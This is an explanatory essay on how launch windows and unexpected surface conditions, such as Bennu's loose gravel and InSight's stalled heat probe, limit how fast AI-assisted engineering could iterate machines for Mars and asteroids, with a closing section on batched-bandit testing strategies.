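The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews NASA's largest projects every year. GAO's *NASA* (2026) covers 18 projects that were building and testing hardware. Together they were 14 years behind their original schedules, an average of about nine months each. The Orion crew capsule, a quiet supersonic aircraft and the radar satellite NISAR account for 9.5 of those years. The other 15 projects were less than four months behind on average.

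The combined delay of NASA's major projects fell from 20.9 years in 2023 to 14.5 in 2024, according to GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024), mainly because two projects that were each four years late were no longer counted. NASA sets a project's official schedule only after the preliminary design, so these figures leave out any earlier delays.

AI could shorten some of these delays more easily than others. Software updates partly caused the last month of the supersonic aircraft's delay, and 25 of NASA's 36 major projects reported effects from staff cuts in 2025. AI might do some of the work those staff did. But GAO describes a set of electric thrusters that must pass 3.5 years of life testing, however quickly engineers design them.

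### A small delay becomes a large one

A few months' delay does little harm to a satellite bound for Earth orbit. NISAR, for example, launched three months late after another Indian mission's launch failed in 2025 and engineers had to check that the same fault would not affect NISAR's rocket. NASA's solar-wind probe IMAP even launched three months early.

Japan's Martian Moons eXploration (MMX) had a similar problem with its rocket and lost about 25 months. The new H3 rocket failed on its first flight in March 2023, 18 months before it was to send MMX to Mars. Japan's space agency, JAXA, wanted to show that the rocket worked before using it for MMX. According to *Japan delays MMX Mars moon sample-return mission to 2026* (2024), the delay moved the launch from September 2024 to late 2026, and the return of samples of the moon Phobos from 2029 to 2031.

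JAXA's need for more ground tests also contributed to the two-year delay, along with the rocket. A finished spacecraft that misses its launch window mostly sits in storage until the next one. Masaki Fujimoto of JAXA told Aviation Week that the engineers were considering only minor improvements to some experiments during the wait (*JAXA Confident On Delayed MMX Martian Moon Mission*).

Two NASA missions also missed their Mars launch windows. Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, was due to leave in autumn 2009, but the motors for its wheels and arm were not ready. It left in November 2011, and the delay added about $400 million to its cost. InSight was three months from its March 2016 window when engineers found a leak in the vacuum chamber around its seismometer. It left in May 2018.

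Europe's Rosalind Franklin rover has been delayed three times, by ten years in total. Its builders moved the launch from 2018 to 2020 because they were behind schedule, then to 2022 because the parachutes and software needed more tests. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Space Agency ended its partnership with Russia, which was to supply the rocket and much of the lander. The rover is now due to launch in 2028. Most of this last six-year delay is the time needed to replace the Russian parts. Launch windows alone can't account for it, because windows to Mars also opened in 2024 and 2026.

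A late launch can also make the flight longer. Psyche missed its 2022 launch period because its flight software and the equipment for testing it arrived late. It launched about 14 months late on a slower route, and will reach its asteroid in August 2029, 43 months after the original arrival date of January 2026.

Faster engineering therefore brings a launch forward only if the craft is ready in time for an earlier window. If a Mars craft is equally likely to be ready at any point in the 26 months between windows, finishing a month sooner leaves the launch date unchanged in 25 cases out of 26 and brings it forward by 26 months in the other. The average gain is still one month, but a manager cannot count on gaining any time.

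### Who left for Mars in late 2026

Three spacecraft left for Mars in the late-2026 window: MMX and the two ESCAPADE probes, which had been waiting in space since 2025. MMX launched on 20 October. JAXA had reserved further launch days only until 7 November (*Launch schedule of the Martian Moons eXploration (MMX) spacecraft*, 2026), so a fault that took three weeks to repair could have delayed the mission another two years. The H3 rocket had failed again in December 2025 (Turnbull, *MMX Lifts Off on Mission to Explore Moons of Mars*, 2026), which left JAXA ten months to fix it. *JAXA's Martian Moons eXploration Mission is on its Way to Mars* (Gough, 2026) gives August 2027 as the arrival date.

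None of the three carries equipment for the surface of Mars. SpaceX had planned to send five Starships in this window but sent none. *Musk on Mars*, a chronology by mceglowski on Substack, collects the dates for Mars that Elon Musk, the company's founder, has announced since 2009. The table gives the main ones since 2016. Its last row comes from *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* in Aerospace America.

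| Date of announcement | First flight without a crew | First flight with a crew |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2016 | 2018 | 2024 |
| February 2017 | 2020 | Not given |
| September 2017 | 2022 | 2024 |
| December 2020 | 2022 | 2026, or 2024 with luck |
| September 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
| May 2025 | 2026 | 2028–29 or, more likely, 2031 |
| August 2025 | About early 2029 | About early 2031 |

SpaceX now offers cargo flights to Mars from 2028 at the earliest. Over the past decade, the planned date of the first flight has slipped by at least ten years, and five launch windows have passed.

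Launch windows explain little of these delays. Even if Mars had been within reach every day, SpaceX could not have sent a Starship there, because the ship had only just reached orbit and had not yet refuelled in space. Design changes also took time. SpaceX had planned to use a modified version of an existing capsule for the 2018 flight, but dropped it in 2017 in favour of a much larger ship. So far, engineering has set the pace, and the windows have only extended each delay to the next possible launch date.

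Launch windows would matter more once the ships could fly. The May 2025 plan had 5 ships landing on Mars in the first window, then 20, 100 and 500 in the next three, so each expansion had to wait 26 months after the one before it. In February 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon first. He argued that a ship can leave for the Moon every 10 days and arrive in two days, so "we can iterate much faster". mceglowski suspects that money is the stronger reason, because SpaceX had just merged with an AI company that needs enormous amounts of capital. Both may be true, and ships can leave for the Moon more often than for Mars whatever Musk's motives are.

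### Counting cycles in a decade

Suppose a machine reaches Mars after eight months and completes its tests after another four, in month 12. Its successor leaves in the first window after it is ready. With windows in months 26, 52 and 78, the time between generations is

26 months × (12 + redesign time in months) / 26, with the fraction rounded up to a whole number

The first row of the table uses Hayabusa2's development time, the shortest of the eight missions. Redesign time includes building and testing on Earth.

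| Redesign time | Successor ready | Successor leaves | Time to spare | Machines tested on Mars in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 years | Month 64 | Month 78 | 14 months | 2 |
| 3 years | Month 48 | Month 52 | 4 months | 2 or 3 |
| 1 year | Month 24 | Month 26 | 2 months | 4 or 5 |
| 3 months | Month 15 | Month 26 | 11 months | 4 or 5 |

The higher numbers apply only if the first window opens within the first four months of the decade. If redesign takes three years, a delay of more than four months would also push the successor into the third window.

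Cutting redesign time from 4.3 years to one year makes generations three times as frequent, but any redesign time up to 14 months has the same effect. Fourteen months is very fast compared with the missions in the table, but not absurdly fast for a machine that changes only in part. A company might reach it with good factories and moderately capable AI, long before engineering took only days.

Redesigning a machine in less than a year still has some value. If the redesign takes a full year, a fault that takes ten weeks to repair delays the company by 26 months, as InSight's leak did. A company that needs only three months could lose almost a year to faults and still make the next launch window. It could instead use that time to test the current machine on Mars for 15 months rather than four. Engineers could then learn more from each round, although the number of rounds would stay the same.

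A company with slow engineers could also launch in every window by running two teams. If each team needs three years, the machine that leaves in month 52 uses results from the first machine, and the one that leaves in month 78 uses results from the machine launched in month 26. Mars would receive as many new designs as with fast engineers, but each would build on the design before last, so lessons would pass from one design to the next half as often. In this case AI would increase the learning between launches but not the number of launches.

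#### An asteroid every six years

If an asteroid has a launch window every six years, the same flight and test times would make the successor ready in month 48, 24 or 15, depending on the redesign time, but it would leave in month 72 in all three cases. Any redesign time up to five years is short enough to meet that window, so faster engineering would gain nothing, even compared with some of today's missions. A decade holds two complete cycles if the first window opens within the first three years, and otherwise only one.

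Real asteroid missions need more time after launch, which leaves engineers less time to prepare the next craft. OSIRIS-REx collected its sample 4.1 years after leaving Earth, and Bennu's synodic period is 6.1 years. If the windows came at even intervals, a team that wanted to learn from the collection would have two years to prepare a successor. If it took 5.3 years, as the original did, it would miss the next window and launch 12.2 years after the first craft. Finishing in under two years would allow a launch 6.1 years after the first, halving the cycle. Halving it again would require either a faster way to reach Bennu or another asteroid similar enough to test the new machine on.

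## Surprises on first contact

The number of rounds a machine needs depends largely on how well its designers know the ground it will touch. Since 2014, spacecraft have touched or struck a comet, four asteroids and a crusted plain on Mars, and each time something differed from what the designers had assumed. Sometimes nobody had measured an important property of the target. At other times, loose material behaved strangely in almost no gravity, or a mechanism failed.

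### Ground that nobody had measured

The Japanese team that sent Hayabusa2 to the asteroid Ryugu had planned for a flat landing area about 100 metres across. When the craft arrived in June 2018, its pictures showed boulders almost everywhere. The team postponed the first landing from October to the following February, mapped the surface more closely and dropped a reflective marker to steer by. They chose a gap six metres wide, about the span of the craft's solar panels, and Hayabusa2 landed about a metre from its target.

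Telescopes had shown that Bennu's surface warmed and cooled quickly, as sand does, so engineers expected patches of fine gravel and designed NASA's OSIRIS-REx for a site 50 metres wide. They found boulders instead. *Near-zero cohesion and loose packing of Bennu's near subsurface* (Walsh, Ballouz and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that pores make up as much as 55% of some boulders. Porous rock also changes temperature quickly, so a more cautious reading of the telescope data would have allowed for both sand and porous rock, but only a visit could show which it was.

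The best site on Bennu was about 16 metres wide. Steering by laser rangefinder was not accurate enough to hit a site that small, so the engineers extended a backup method, the same kind of map-matching that Perseverance later used to land. The spacecraft touched down within a metre of its target.

The asteroid that China's Tianwen-2 sampled, 2016 HO3 or Kamoʻoalewa, turned out to be much smaller than expected. Through a telescope, such an object is only a point of light, and a small bright asteroid can look the same as a large dark one. Peng (2026), in *China’s asteroid hunter nears target after 400 days*, quotes Zhang Pengfei of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose team had estimated a width of about 57 metres. The first close image suggested 20 to 30 metres. A mining company that had planned for 57 metres would have found about a twelfth of the ore it expected.

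Kamoʻoalewa also turns once every 28 minutes. If it is as dense as ordinary rock, the spin at its equator pushes material outward about 20 times as strongly as gravity pulls it in. Because the surface was unknown, Tianwen-2's designers gave it three ways to collect a sample: touching the surface briefly, hovering and scooping, or anchoring itself with a claw, according to Scientific American's *China’s Tianwen-2 spacecraft just arrived at a mysterious ‘quasi-moon’ of Earth*. For its first sample, the spacecraft matched the asteroid's rotation from a height of 30 metres, descended, and collected material with brushes and jets of gas, Xinhua reports.

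#### The mole on Mars

The most expensive surprise of this kind happened on Mars, where NASA had already landed seven times. Its InSight lander carried a 40-centimetre probe, nicknamed the mole, designed to hammer itself three to five metres into the ground and measure the heat flowing out of the planet. Each hammer blow also pushed the casing backwards, and the designers relied on loose sand to grip it and absorb part of the recoil.

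*The InSight-HP3 Mole on Mars* (Spohn, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the mole failed to dig as planned. On 1 March 2019 the team commanded the mole to dig to 70 centimetres, which they expected to take a few hundred strokes. It made 3,881 strokes without reaching that depth. Suspecting a stone or gravel, the team ordered another 4,720, which made no progress. The top few tens of centimetres of soil were a crust that held together and did not close around the casing, so the mole bounced in its hole. The team spent almost two years pushing the mole and the soil with the lander's arm. They got the whole mole below the surface, but it could not dig further without help. They gave up on 9 January 2021, and the mission lost one of its main scientific measurements.

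The mole itself worked well. It made about 12,000 strokes on Mars with no sign of wear, and similar moles on Earth had survived more than 60,000. The designers had some warning of difficult soils. Earlier landers had found crusty soil elsewhere on Mars, and the mole had struggled in the laboratory in a sharp-edged sand made from crushed basalt. The team largely stopped using that sand because no data suggested that Martian sand was like it, and they judged that they lacked the time and money to redesign the mole for difficult soils.

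A leak in InSight's seismometer delayed the launch by two years, and the mole's engineers used the extra time to strengthen its wiring and connectors. If they had known about the crust, they could have used at least part of the delay to redesign the mole. Spohn and colleagues conclude that a heavier mole could have had little or no recoil, and that in crusted soil a mole needs support until it reaches a depth of about twice its length.

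Engineers could not make any of those changes to the mole already on Mars. The next launch window opened in July 2020, 16 months after the first failure. A team that diagnosed the problem and built a heavier mole in that time could have landed it in February 2021, a month after the last attempt to save the old one.

### Grains in almost no gravity

When OSIRIS-REx pressed its sampling head into Bennu at 10 centimetres a second, the ground barely resisted. Walsh and colleagues found that before the craft released its gas, the force never exceeded 10 to 15 newtons, the weight of a litre or so of water on Earth. In their simulations, tightly packed gravel resisted with more than 60 newtons in most cases. From the measured force, they calculated that the top layer has a density of 440 to 600 kilograms per cubic metre, at most half that of the asteroid as a whole.

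Bennu's gravity is too weak to pack the upper grains together, and the grains hardly stick to one another. Their cohesion is probably below about two pascals, roughly the pressure of two sheets of paper on a table. The cohesion of lunar soil can reach 4,000 pascals.

The soft ground did no harm because OSIRIS-REx was due to back away after about six seconds. Soft ground would be a much bigger problem for a mine. A one-tonne digger on Bennu would weigh about 0.08 newtons, as much as a coin on Earth, so it would lift itself off the ground if it pushed down with more force than that. It would have to hold on to something, and loose gravel offers very little grip.

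At Ryugu, Hayabusa2 fired a two-kilogram copper projectile into the surface at two kilometres a second. The team had expected a crater a few metres wide in hard ground and perhaps ten in loose sand, but it was about 14.5 metres wide. On Earth, gravity and the strength of the ground soon stop a crater from growing. Ryugu's gravity is tens of thousands of times weaker, and Walsh and colleagues cite an effective strength of less than 1.3 pascals for its surface.

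#### What DART did to Dimorphos

NASA crashed the 580-kilogram DART spacecraft into Dimorphos to test whether a collision could change an asteroid's orbit. *First Close-Up Images of Asteroid Struck by NASA Reveal a Giant Crater* (Starr, 2026) reports that NASA set the threshold for success at a 73-second cut in the time Dimorphos takes to orbit Didymos, its larger companion. The impact shortened the orbit by 33 minutes.

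Much of the push came from rock that the impact threw backwards, which drove the asteroid forward as exhaust drives a rocket. Researchers measure the effect with a factor called beta:

beta = momentum the asteroid gained / momentum the spacecraft brought

Beta, the ratio of the momentum the target gains to the momentum the spacecraft brings, is 1 if the spacecraft simply buries itself. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) gives a value of 2.2 to 4.9 for DART, depending on the density of Dimorphos, which nobody had measured directly. Without the recoil from ejected debris, the collision would have shortened Dimorphos's orbital period by only about 7 to 15 minutes.

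*Effects of impact and target parameters* (2022), which summarised simulations made before NASA's spacecraft hit the asteroid, gave a fivefold range of possible deflections (1 to 5). The actual deflection fell within that range, although Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) says it was larger than models had predicted. The range was wide because nobody knew how strong the asteroid was or how its rocks fitted together. A company that wanted to move a similar asteroid by ramming it could not have known beforehand whether it needed one spacecraft or five.

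Hera's first close images of Dimorphos, from November 2026, brought more surprises. Simulations published in 2024 had suggested that the impact might have rearranged the whole asteroid without leaving a distinct crater. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) reports a crater across the asteroid's full width, while the boulder fields elsewhere look the same as before. The asteroid also now tumbles chaotically.

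Hundreds of boulders orbit the asteroids Didymos and Dimorphos, and Hera's team must plan around them as the spacecraft moves closer. If the DART impact threw them into orbit, blasting on a small asteroid could surround a mine with debris for years. Hera's team should learn more after the spacecraft releases two small satellites in January 2027, one of which will study the interior of Dimorphos.

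### When the mechanism fails

The European lander Philae touched down on comet 67P in November 2014 at about one metre a second. Two harpoons were meant to anchor it while a small thruster on top held it down. The thruster had failed a check before the descent, and the harpoons did not fire. Philae weighed about as much there as one or two paper clips on Earth, so it bounced. It drifted and bumped across the comet for two hours and stopped about a kilometre away in the shade of a cliff, where its solar panels got too little light to recharge it. Its main battery ran out after about two and a half days. Philae completed most of its first set of measurements, but its drill apparently collected no sample.

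More testing of the harpoons and thruster might have prevented this, though both had spent ten years in space before the landing. Even working harpoons would have faced ground that varied greatly in strength, which the designers could not have learned from telescopes. At its final resting place, Philae could not hammer a probe into the surface, which suggested a strength of at least two million pascals. At a spot where it had bounced, scientists later found a dent in ice with a strength of less than 12 pascals, softer than the foam on a cappuccino.

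At Bennu, OSIRIS-REx's sampling head sank so deep and took in so much gravel that stones wedged its flap open, and material began to drift out. The team cancelled a manoeuvre meant to weigh the sample and sealed the head in its capsule early. The spacecraft still brought back 121.6 grams, twice its target. On Earth, two fasteners on the sampling head stuck, and technicians needed about three months to make new tools and free them. A company that had to send those tools to Bennu could have waited years for a launch window.

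### What operators could fix from Earth

The table sorts these surprises by cause and by what happened next. A change of procedure includes new software.

| Target | Surprise | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryugu | Boulders everywhere | Unmeasured property | Changed procedure |
| Bennu | Boulders instead of gravel | Unmeasured property | Changed procedure |
| Kamoʻoalewa | About half the expected width | Unmeasured property | Changed procedure |
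| Bennu | Sampler flap jammed open | Mechanical fault | Changed procedure |
| Mars | Crust gave too little grip | Unmeasured property | Needed new hardware |
| Comet 67P | Ground too hard for the probe | Unmeasured property | Needed new hardware |
| Comet 67P | Thruster and harpoons failed | Mechanical fault | Needed new hardware |
| Ryugu | Unexpectedly large crater | Physics of low gravity | No fix needed |
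| Bennu | Almost no resistance | Physics of low gravity | No fix needed |
| Dimorphos | Strong recoil from debris | Physics of low gravity | No fix needed |
| Dimorphos | Boulders in orbit | Physics of low gravity, probably | Still open |

Operators overcame four of the eleven surprises without new hardware, and three did no harm to the mission. The sorting is rough, because some of the surprises listed under low gravity also arose from a property nobody had measured. For example, the simulations for Bennu could handle both loose and tight packing, but nobody knew which to assume.

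The three surprises that needed new hardware all involved machines that had to grip the ground or push into it. The craft that coped could stay in space, look for a better spot and touch the surface for only a few seconds. A mine would have to grip the ground and dig into it, which Philae and the mole could not do. Two machines are too few to estimate a failure rate, but successful sampling missions are weak evidence that a digger would work on its first trip.

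### Sending a scout first

A mining company would surely measure the ground before designing a digger, so it might meet fewer surprises than these craft, most of which were the first to visit their targets. The mole is an exception, because its designers had data from many earlier landings. Sending a scout first also adds a mission to the schedule. If a Mars scout leaves in month 0, arrives in month 8 and measures for four months, a digger that uses its results leaves in month 26 and arrives in month 34. A digger sent in month 0 without a scout would arrive in month 8. If it failed, its successor would also arrive in month 34, provided the engineers could tell what had gone wrong.

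Sending a scout first therefore doesn't produce a working machine any sooner than gambling on a digger would, but a scout costs far less than a failed digger. At SpaceX's advertised price, landing a 100-kilogram scout on Mars would cost $10 million, compared with $2 billion for a 20-tonne digger. A scout can also carry better instruments for finding out why a machine would fail, and its results help with all later equipment on the same ground, including wheels, foundations and conveyor belts. If ten generations of equipment follow, one extra wait of 26 months matters little, though the wait of about six years for Bennu matters more.

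The scout would have to touch the ground. OSIRIS-REx studied Bennu from nearby for almost two years, and its team had good reason to think the surface was weak, but only contact showed how loosely the top layer was packed. A scout might be able to test many places quickly with gas from a thruster. *Mobilization of Unconsolidated Granular Material on Asteroid (101955) Bennu by Spacecraft Interaction* shows that thruster plumes can reveal how easily grains move, over a much larger area than the sampling head touched.

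Even contact tests only a shallow layer. The force on the sampling head probably reflected the top 10 to 20 centimetres, which a mine might dig through on its first day. Both Bennu and Ryugu show signs of stronger material deeper down, so a useful scout for a mine would have to dig a small pit.

A company could avoid the extra wait by sending the scout and the digger together. The digger would stay in orbit while the scout measured the ground. The digger's operators could then choose a site, change its software and pick from several tools on board. Tianwen-2 used this approach on a small scale. The extra tools would take up payload, and they might all be unsuited to the ground.

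### From one asteroid to the next

Ryugu and Bennu are good evidence that some lessons from one asteroid apply to another. Both are dark heaps of rubble with many boulders and very weak surfaces. An engineer who knew Ryugu well would have made better guesses about Bennu than one who knew only the telescope data. But Itokawa, an asteroid that a Japanese craft sampled in 2005, has wide patches of fine material, and a designer who used it as the model would have wrongly expected the same on Bennu.

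Rubble piles that look alike can also have different structures inside, according to Wuhan University, which describes a gravity study that found a less dense region near one asteroid's equator. Kamoʻoalewa spins so fast that a loose heap should shed material, so it may instead be a single boulder or a few pieces stuck together. Patrick Michel, who leads Hera's science team, told Scientific American that a company looking for resources would find more small asteroids than large ones, and that the small ones all spin fast. If so, many potential targets would be unlike Bennu and Ryugu.

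Methods that work at one asteroid carry over to others better than measurements do. Steering by pictures should work at any asteroid with visible features, and the physics of weak gravity applies to all of them. But the density, strength and grain size of the ground have to be measured at each asteroid, at least until scouting missions have sampled enough asteroids to show which types are reliably alike.

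Findings from one mission can also come too late to change the next craft's hardware. When Hayabusa2 sent back its first close pictures of Ryugu's boulders in June 2018, OSIRIS-REx had already been flying for 21 months. The OSIRIS-REx team could still improve the navigation software, but they could not change the sampling head.

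## Whether simulation and better design can replace off-world tests

NASA could not fully test the James Webb Space Telescope, the Curiosity rover's landing system or the Ingenuity helicopter before launch, yet each worked on the first attempt. If engineers and AI could do as well with a digger or a smelter, they would need fewer rounds of off-world testing, and launch windows would delay them less.

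### What worked first time

Webb had to travel folded up because its mirror is 6.5 metres wide and the largest rocket nose available to its designers had only 4.6 metres of usable width. In space it had to unfold the mirror and stretch out a five-layer sunshield the size of a tennis court. A complete test was impossible, according to Leitner and Hyde, two NASA engineers who assessed the risks a year before the December 2021 launch. The whole observatory was too big for a vacuum chamber, and gravity made it sag in ways no system of pulleys could cancel.

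The builders tested the telescope in parts instead. According to Northrop Grumman's *Digital Modeling for Out-of-This-World Environments*, they simulated how the sunshield would behave on Earth, checked the results against a physical model, and then used the simulation to predict how it would behave without gravity. They also left margins for stray light, blurred images and temperature errors. No trial of the sunshield went entirely well, but each folding wore the material, and NASA eventually stopped testing because another trial would probably have done more harm than good. Leitner and Hyde estimated a 0.1% to 2% chance that some effect hidden by Earth's gravity would ruin the mission.

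*Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, by Kalia, Evans and colleagues, counts 344 items whose failure would probably have ended the mission. These included 178 release devices, each with a conservatively estimated reliability of about 0.9994 to 0.9996. If the devices failed independently, the chance that all 178 would work was only 90% to 93%. Webb's success shows that the method can work, but NASA may also have been lucky.

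In 2012 Curiosity became the first spacecraft to land by sky crane, a rocket-powered frame that lowered the rover to the ground on cables. Engineers could rehearse single steps on Earth, as JPL's *Landing System Drop Test* (2011) shows with a second rover built for testing, but they could not rehearse the whole descent because Mars has thinner air and weaker gravity. They relied instead on a simulation that tracked 14 separate bodies, including the parachute and the heat shield. Way's *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* (2013) compares the real landing with 8,001 simulated ones, each run with random variations in 682 inputs. Curiosity came down 2.4 km from its target, well inside the predicted area of about 19 by 6 km.

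Ingenuity, the small helicopter that flew from Perseverance's landing site in 2021, came closest to being fully tested on Earth. Air on Mars is only about 1% as dense as on Earth, so engineers filled a vacuum chamber 7.6 metres wide with thin carbon dioxide and hung the helicopter from a motorised cord that cancelled two-thirds of its weight, according to JPL's *NASA's Mars Helicopter Completes Flight Tests* (2019). A close copy flew for a total of more than 75 minutes, and the helicopter bound for Mars flew for one minute, five centimetres off the floor. The chamber was too small for free forward flight, so the team simulated forward flight with arrays of fans, according to Caltech's *How Do You Test a Helicopter Bound for Mars?* The first flight on Mars repeated a chamber test almost exactly, as the engineer Bob Balaram had told The Robot Report it would.

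Ingenuity had failures too, but they happened on Earth. An engineer quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside Ingenuity with AeroVironment* recalls that the first small demonstrators, flown in the chamber in 2014, were "relatively uncontrollable". The team could change the design and try again without waiting for a launch window.

In all three cases the designers knew the main forces and had measured most of what they needed. Gravity, sunlight and radio waves follow well-tested laws, which is also why Arthur C. Clarke could propose communications satellites about 19 years before they worked. Epoch AI gives this as an example of successful design on paper. The designers also chose systems they could test in pieces. *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* (Villar, Giovingo and colleagues, 2018) describes an effort to design Perseverance's landing system and its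 test programme together for this reason.

This certainty took a lot of money and time. Webb cost $10 billion and took about 20 years, and Kalia and colleagues cite a review that blamed human errors for $600 million of the cost and 18 months of delay. Ingenuity took more than six years to design and test, according to the National Academies' *Taking Flight*, and cost $80 million, according to The Planetary Society's *Ingenuity, NASA’s Mars Helicopter*. AI could probably shorten such programmes a great deal, since much of the work is analysis, planning and checking, but none of these three machines had to dig.

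### Numbers that nobody has measured

Even Curiosity met much stronger drag in the upper atmosphere than its simulation had predicted. The craft slowed enough to begin steering after 45.875 seconds, whereas this took at least 46.0 seconds in every simulated landing. Way could not tell whether the air was denser than modelled or the craft's shape caused more drag.

The error did no harm because Curiosity measured its own deceleration and steered to correct its path. Earlier craft that could not steer had landing areas about 100 km long. A designer can therefore tolerate a wrong number if the machine can detect the resulting error and has enough control to correct it.

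The ground of an asteroid offers less room for correction. Suppose a company wants to know whether the side of a pit on Bennu will stand up. A standard formula from soil mechanics gives a cautious estimate of the tallest vertical wall that will hold:

height = 4 × cohesion / (density × gravity)

A computer can accurately simulate a pit on the asteroid Bennu whether or not the surface material is cohesive, but someone has to measure the cohesion to find out whether a company's pit walls will stand. OSIRIS-REx showed only that the cohesion is probably below about two pascals. Bennu's top layer has a density of about 500 kilograms per cubic metre, and its gravity is about 0.00008 metres per second squared. Under those conditions, a vertical wall ten metres high will stand if the cohesion is 0.1 pascals, but no vertical wall will stand if it is zero.

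Physical tests on Earth can also mislead. Engineers have often tested Moon and Mars rovers by driving a lightened copy over sand, so that its wheels press down as they would in weaker gravity. In 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used simulations to show that this method overlooks the effect of Earth's gravity on the sand, which makes it firmer than it would be on the Moon. The tests of Ingenuity with a cord did not have this problem, because the engineers could set the density of the air directly.

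Physical contact is difficult to simulate even on Earth, where engineers can measure the objects involved. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube using the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand succeeded with 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones. Simulation has worked better for walking robots. Researchers trained them on simulated ground with randomly varied friction and shape, and the real robots then crossed mud, snow and rubble that the simulation had never included. They could detect when a foot slipped and adjust the next step. However, a walking robot can usually get up after a fall, whereas a drill may jam permanently.

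### A thousand nuclear tests first

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case in which simulation replaced full tests. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and none since. Its laboratories still assess every year whether the weapons would work. They take some apart to look for ageing, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, and simulate complete explosions on some of the world's fastest computers.

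This programme, called stockpile stewardship, relies on data from the old tests, which the laboratories use to check and adjust their simulations. It also deals mostly with designs the laboratories have already tested. A company with a new Martian digger would have neither advantage. The nuclear tests took place over 47 years, at an average of one every 16 days. In the same time, launch windows would allow about 22 rounds of testing on Mars.

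The same laboratories' predictions were less accurate outside the range of their data. Simulations had suggested that the National Ignition Facility would achieve a self-heating fusion burn in a campaign that ended in 2012, but success took another ten years of experiments. Shortly before the successful shot in December 2022, a machine-learning model that combined simulations with results from earlier shots estimated the chance of ignition at about 74%. AI can evidently get more out of test results, but that model still relied on data from years of real shots.

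### Flying and fixing

SpaceX has usually preferred to fly early, accept the loss of some vehicles and correct the faults. In August 2008 its first rocket, Falcon 1, failed for the third time. A new engine kept producing a little thrust after it shut down, so the lower stage ran into the upper one after separation. Ground tests had not revealed this thrust because air pressure hid it. SpaceX lengthened the pause before separation, and the next rocket reached orbit eight weeks later.

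Starship's first full flight ended in an explosion in April 2023, and SpaceX first caught a returning booster on the fifth flight, 18 months later. Five flights, one at each Mars launch window, would take more than eight and a half years from first to last, because the windows open about every 26 months.

Fly-and-fix therefore suits places where launches are frequent and failures are cheap. For Mars, a company could use this method for every part it can test on Earth and reserve careful analysis for the rest. Each failed flight also provides data that improves the next simulation.

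### Limits outside the AI

Forecasters disagree about how much the outside world will slow AI's effects. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, lists the speed of the outside world and a lack of data among the limits. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei also argues that a large project may have a minimum duration because hardware takes time and many experiments must be done in sequence.

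Amodei nevertheless thinks that more talented researchers could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast. Some discoveries came late even though the information was available. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. The failed mole on Mars was partly such a case, since earlier landers had found crusty soil and a better designer might have taken that warning more seriously. Over longer periods, Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many limits, for example through new kinds of experiment. A forum reply, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident most of these bottlenecks cannot be sped up or avoided.

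The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In a guide to their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on AI's power are external, so AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They are thinking mostly of how people and organisations adopt technology. Some of their reasons apply less to an uncrewed asteroid mine, which has no customers to retrain or pedestrians to protect.

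Narayanan's argument about learning from real use applies more strongly here. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan points out that AI agents do worst where errors have serious consequences. The failure of a digger on Mars would have very serious consequences. But Narayanan also accepts that "truly convincing simulations" would count heavily against a speed limit.

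Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes a similar point using the example of a robot factory. Engineers must find, install and test improvements over several rounds, no matter how many join the team. A sufficiently accurate simulator would let them run the tests at the same time. For off-world machines, the disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone has measured enough of the site to build such a simulator.

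### Many variants in one window

A company that cannot predict which design will work can send several. Mathematicians study a simple version of this choice called the bandit problem. A gambler has T pulls to divide among a fixed set of slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. The gambler's regret is the money lost compared with pulling the best machine every time. In the batched version, the gambler makes the pulls in rounds and sees results only at the end of each round.

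Surprisingly few rounds are enough. After t pulls of a machine, the gambler knows its average payout to within about 1/√t. A machine that still looks competitive can therefore be worse than the best by only about that much, and playing on until pull s costs at most about s/√t. Even with feedback after every pull, the unavoidable loss in the worst case is about √T. To keep each round's loss near that level, the next round can run until

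s = √(T × t)

With 10,000 pulls, the first four rounds can end at about pulls 100, 1,000, 3,160 and 5,620, and the fifth can run to the end. Squaring the number of pulls to 100 million adds only about one more round, because the number of rounds grows like log log T, where T is the number of pulls. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) proved in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* that, for any fixed number of options, this many rounds is enough to match the results of feedback after every pull, apart from logarithmic factors.

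If each pull is a digger sent to Mars, the company could deliver 10,000 diggers in five windows, starting with 100 of various types and sending more of the better types each time. The last batch would leave less than nine years after the first. Sending one digger per window would take more than 21,000 years.

The number of rounds needed depends on the standard of success. If some options are clearly worse than others, a gambler who sees each result before the next pull can keep the loss much lower, growing only like log T over T pulls. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) reports that matching this takes nearly log T rounds. With B rounds, the paper's method guarantees only a limit on the loss that is higher by a factor of T^(1/B). For 10,000 pulls, that factor is 100 with two rounds and about 6 with five. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) notes that clinical trials often have far fewer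 rounds than log T, because doctors treat patients in a few large groups.

But regret compares each choice only with the best option on the list. If every digger on the list jams in crusted soil, the method finds the one that jams least. Engineers must then add a new option, which takes another round.

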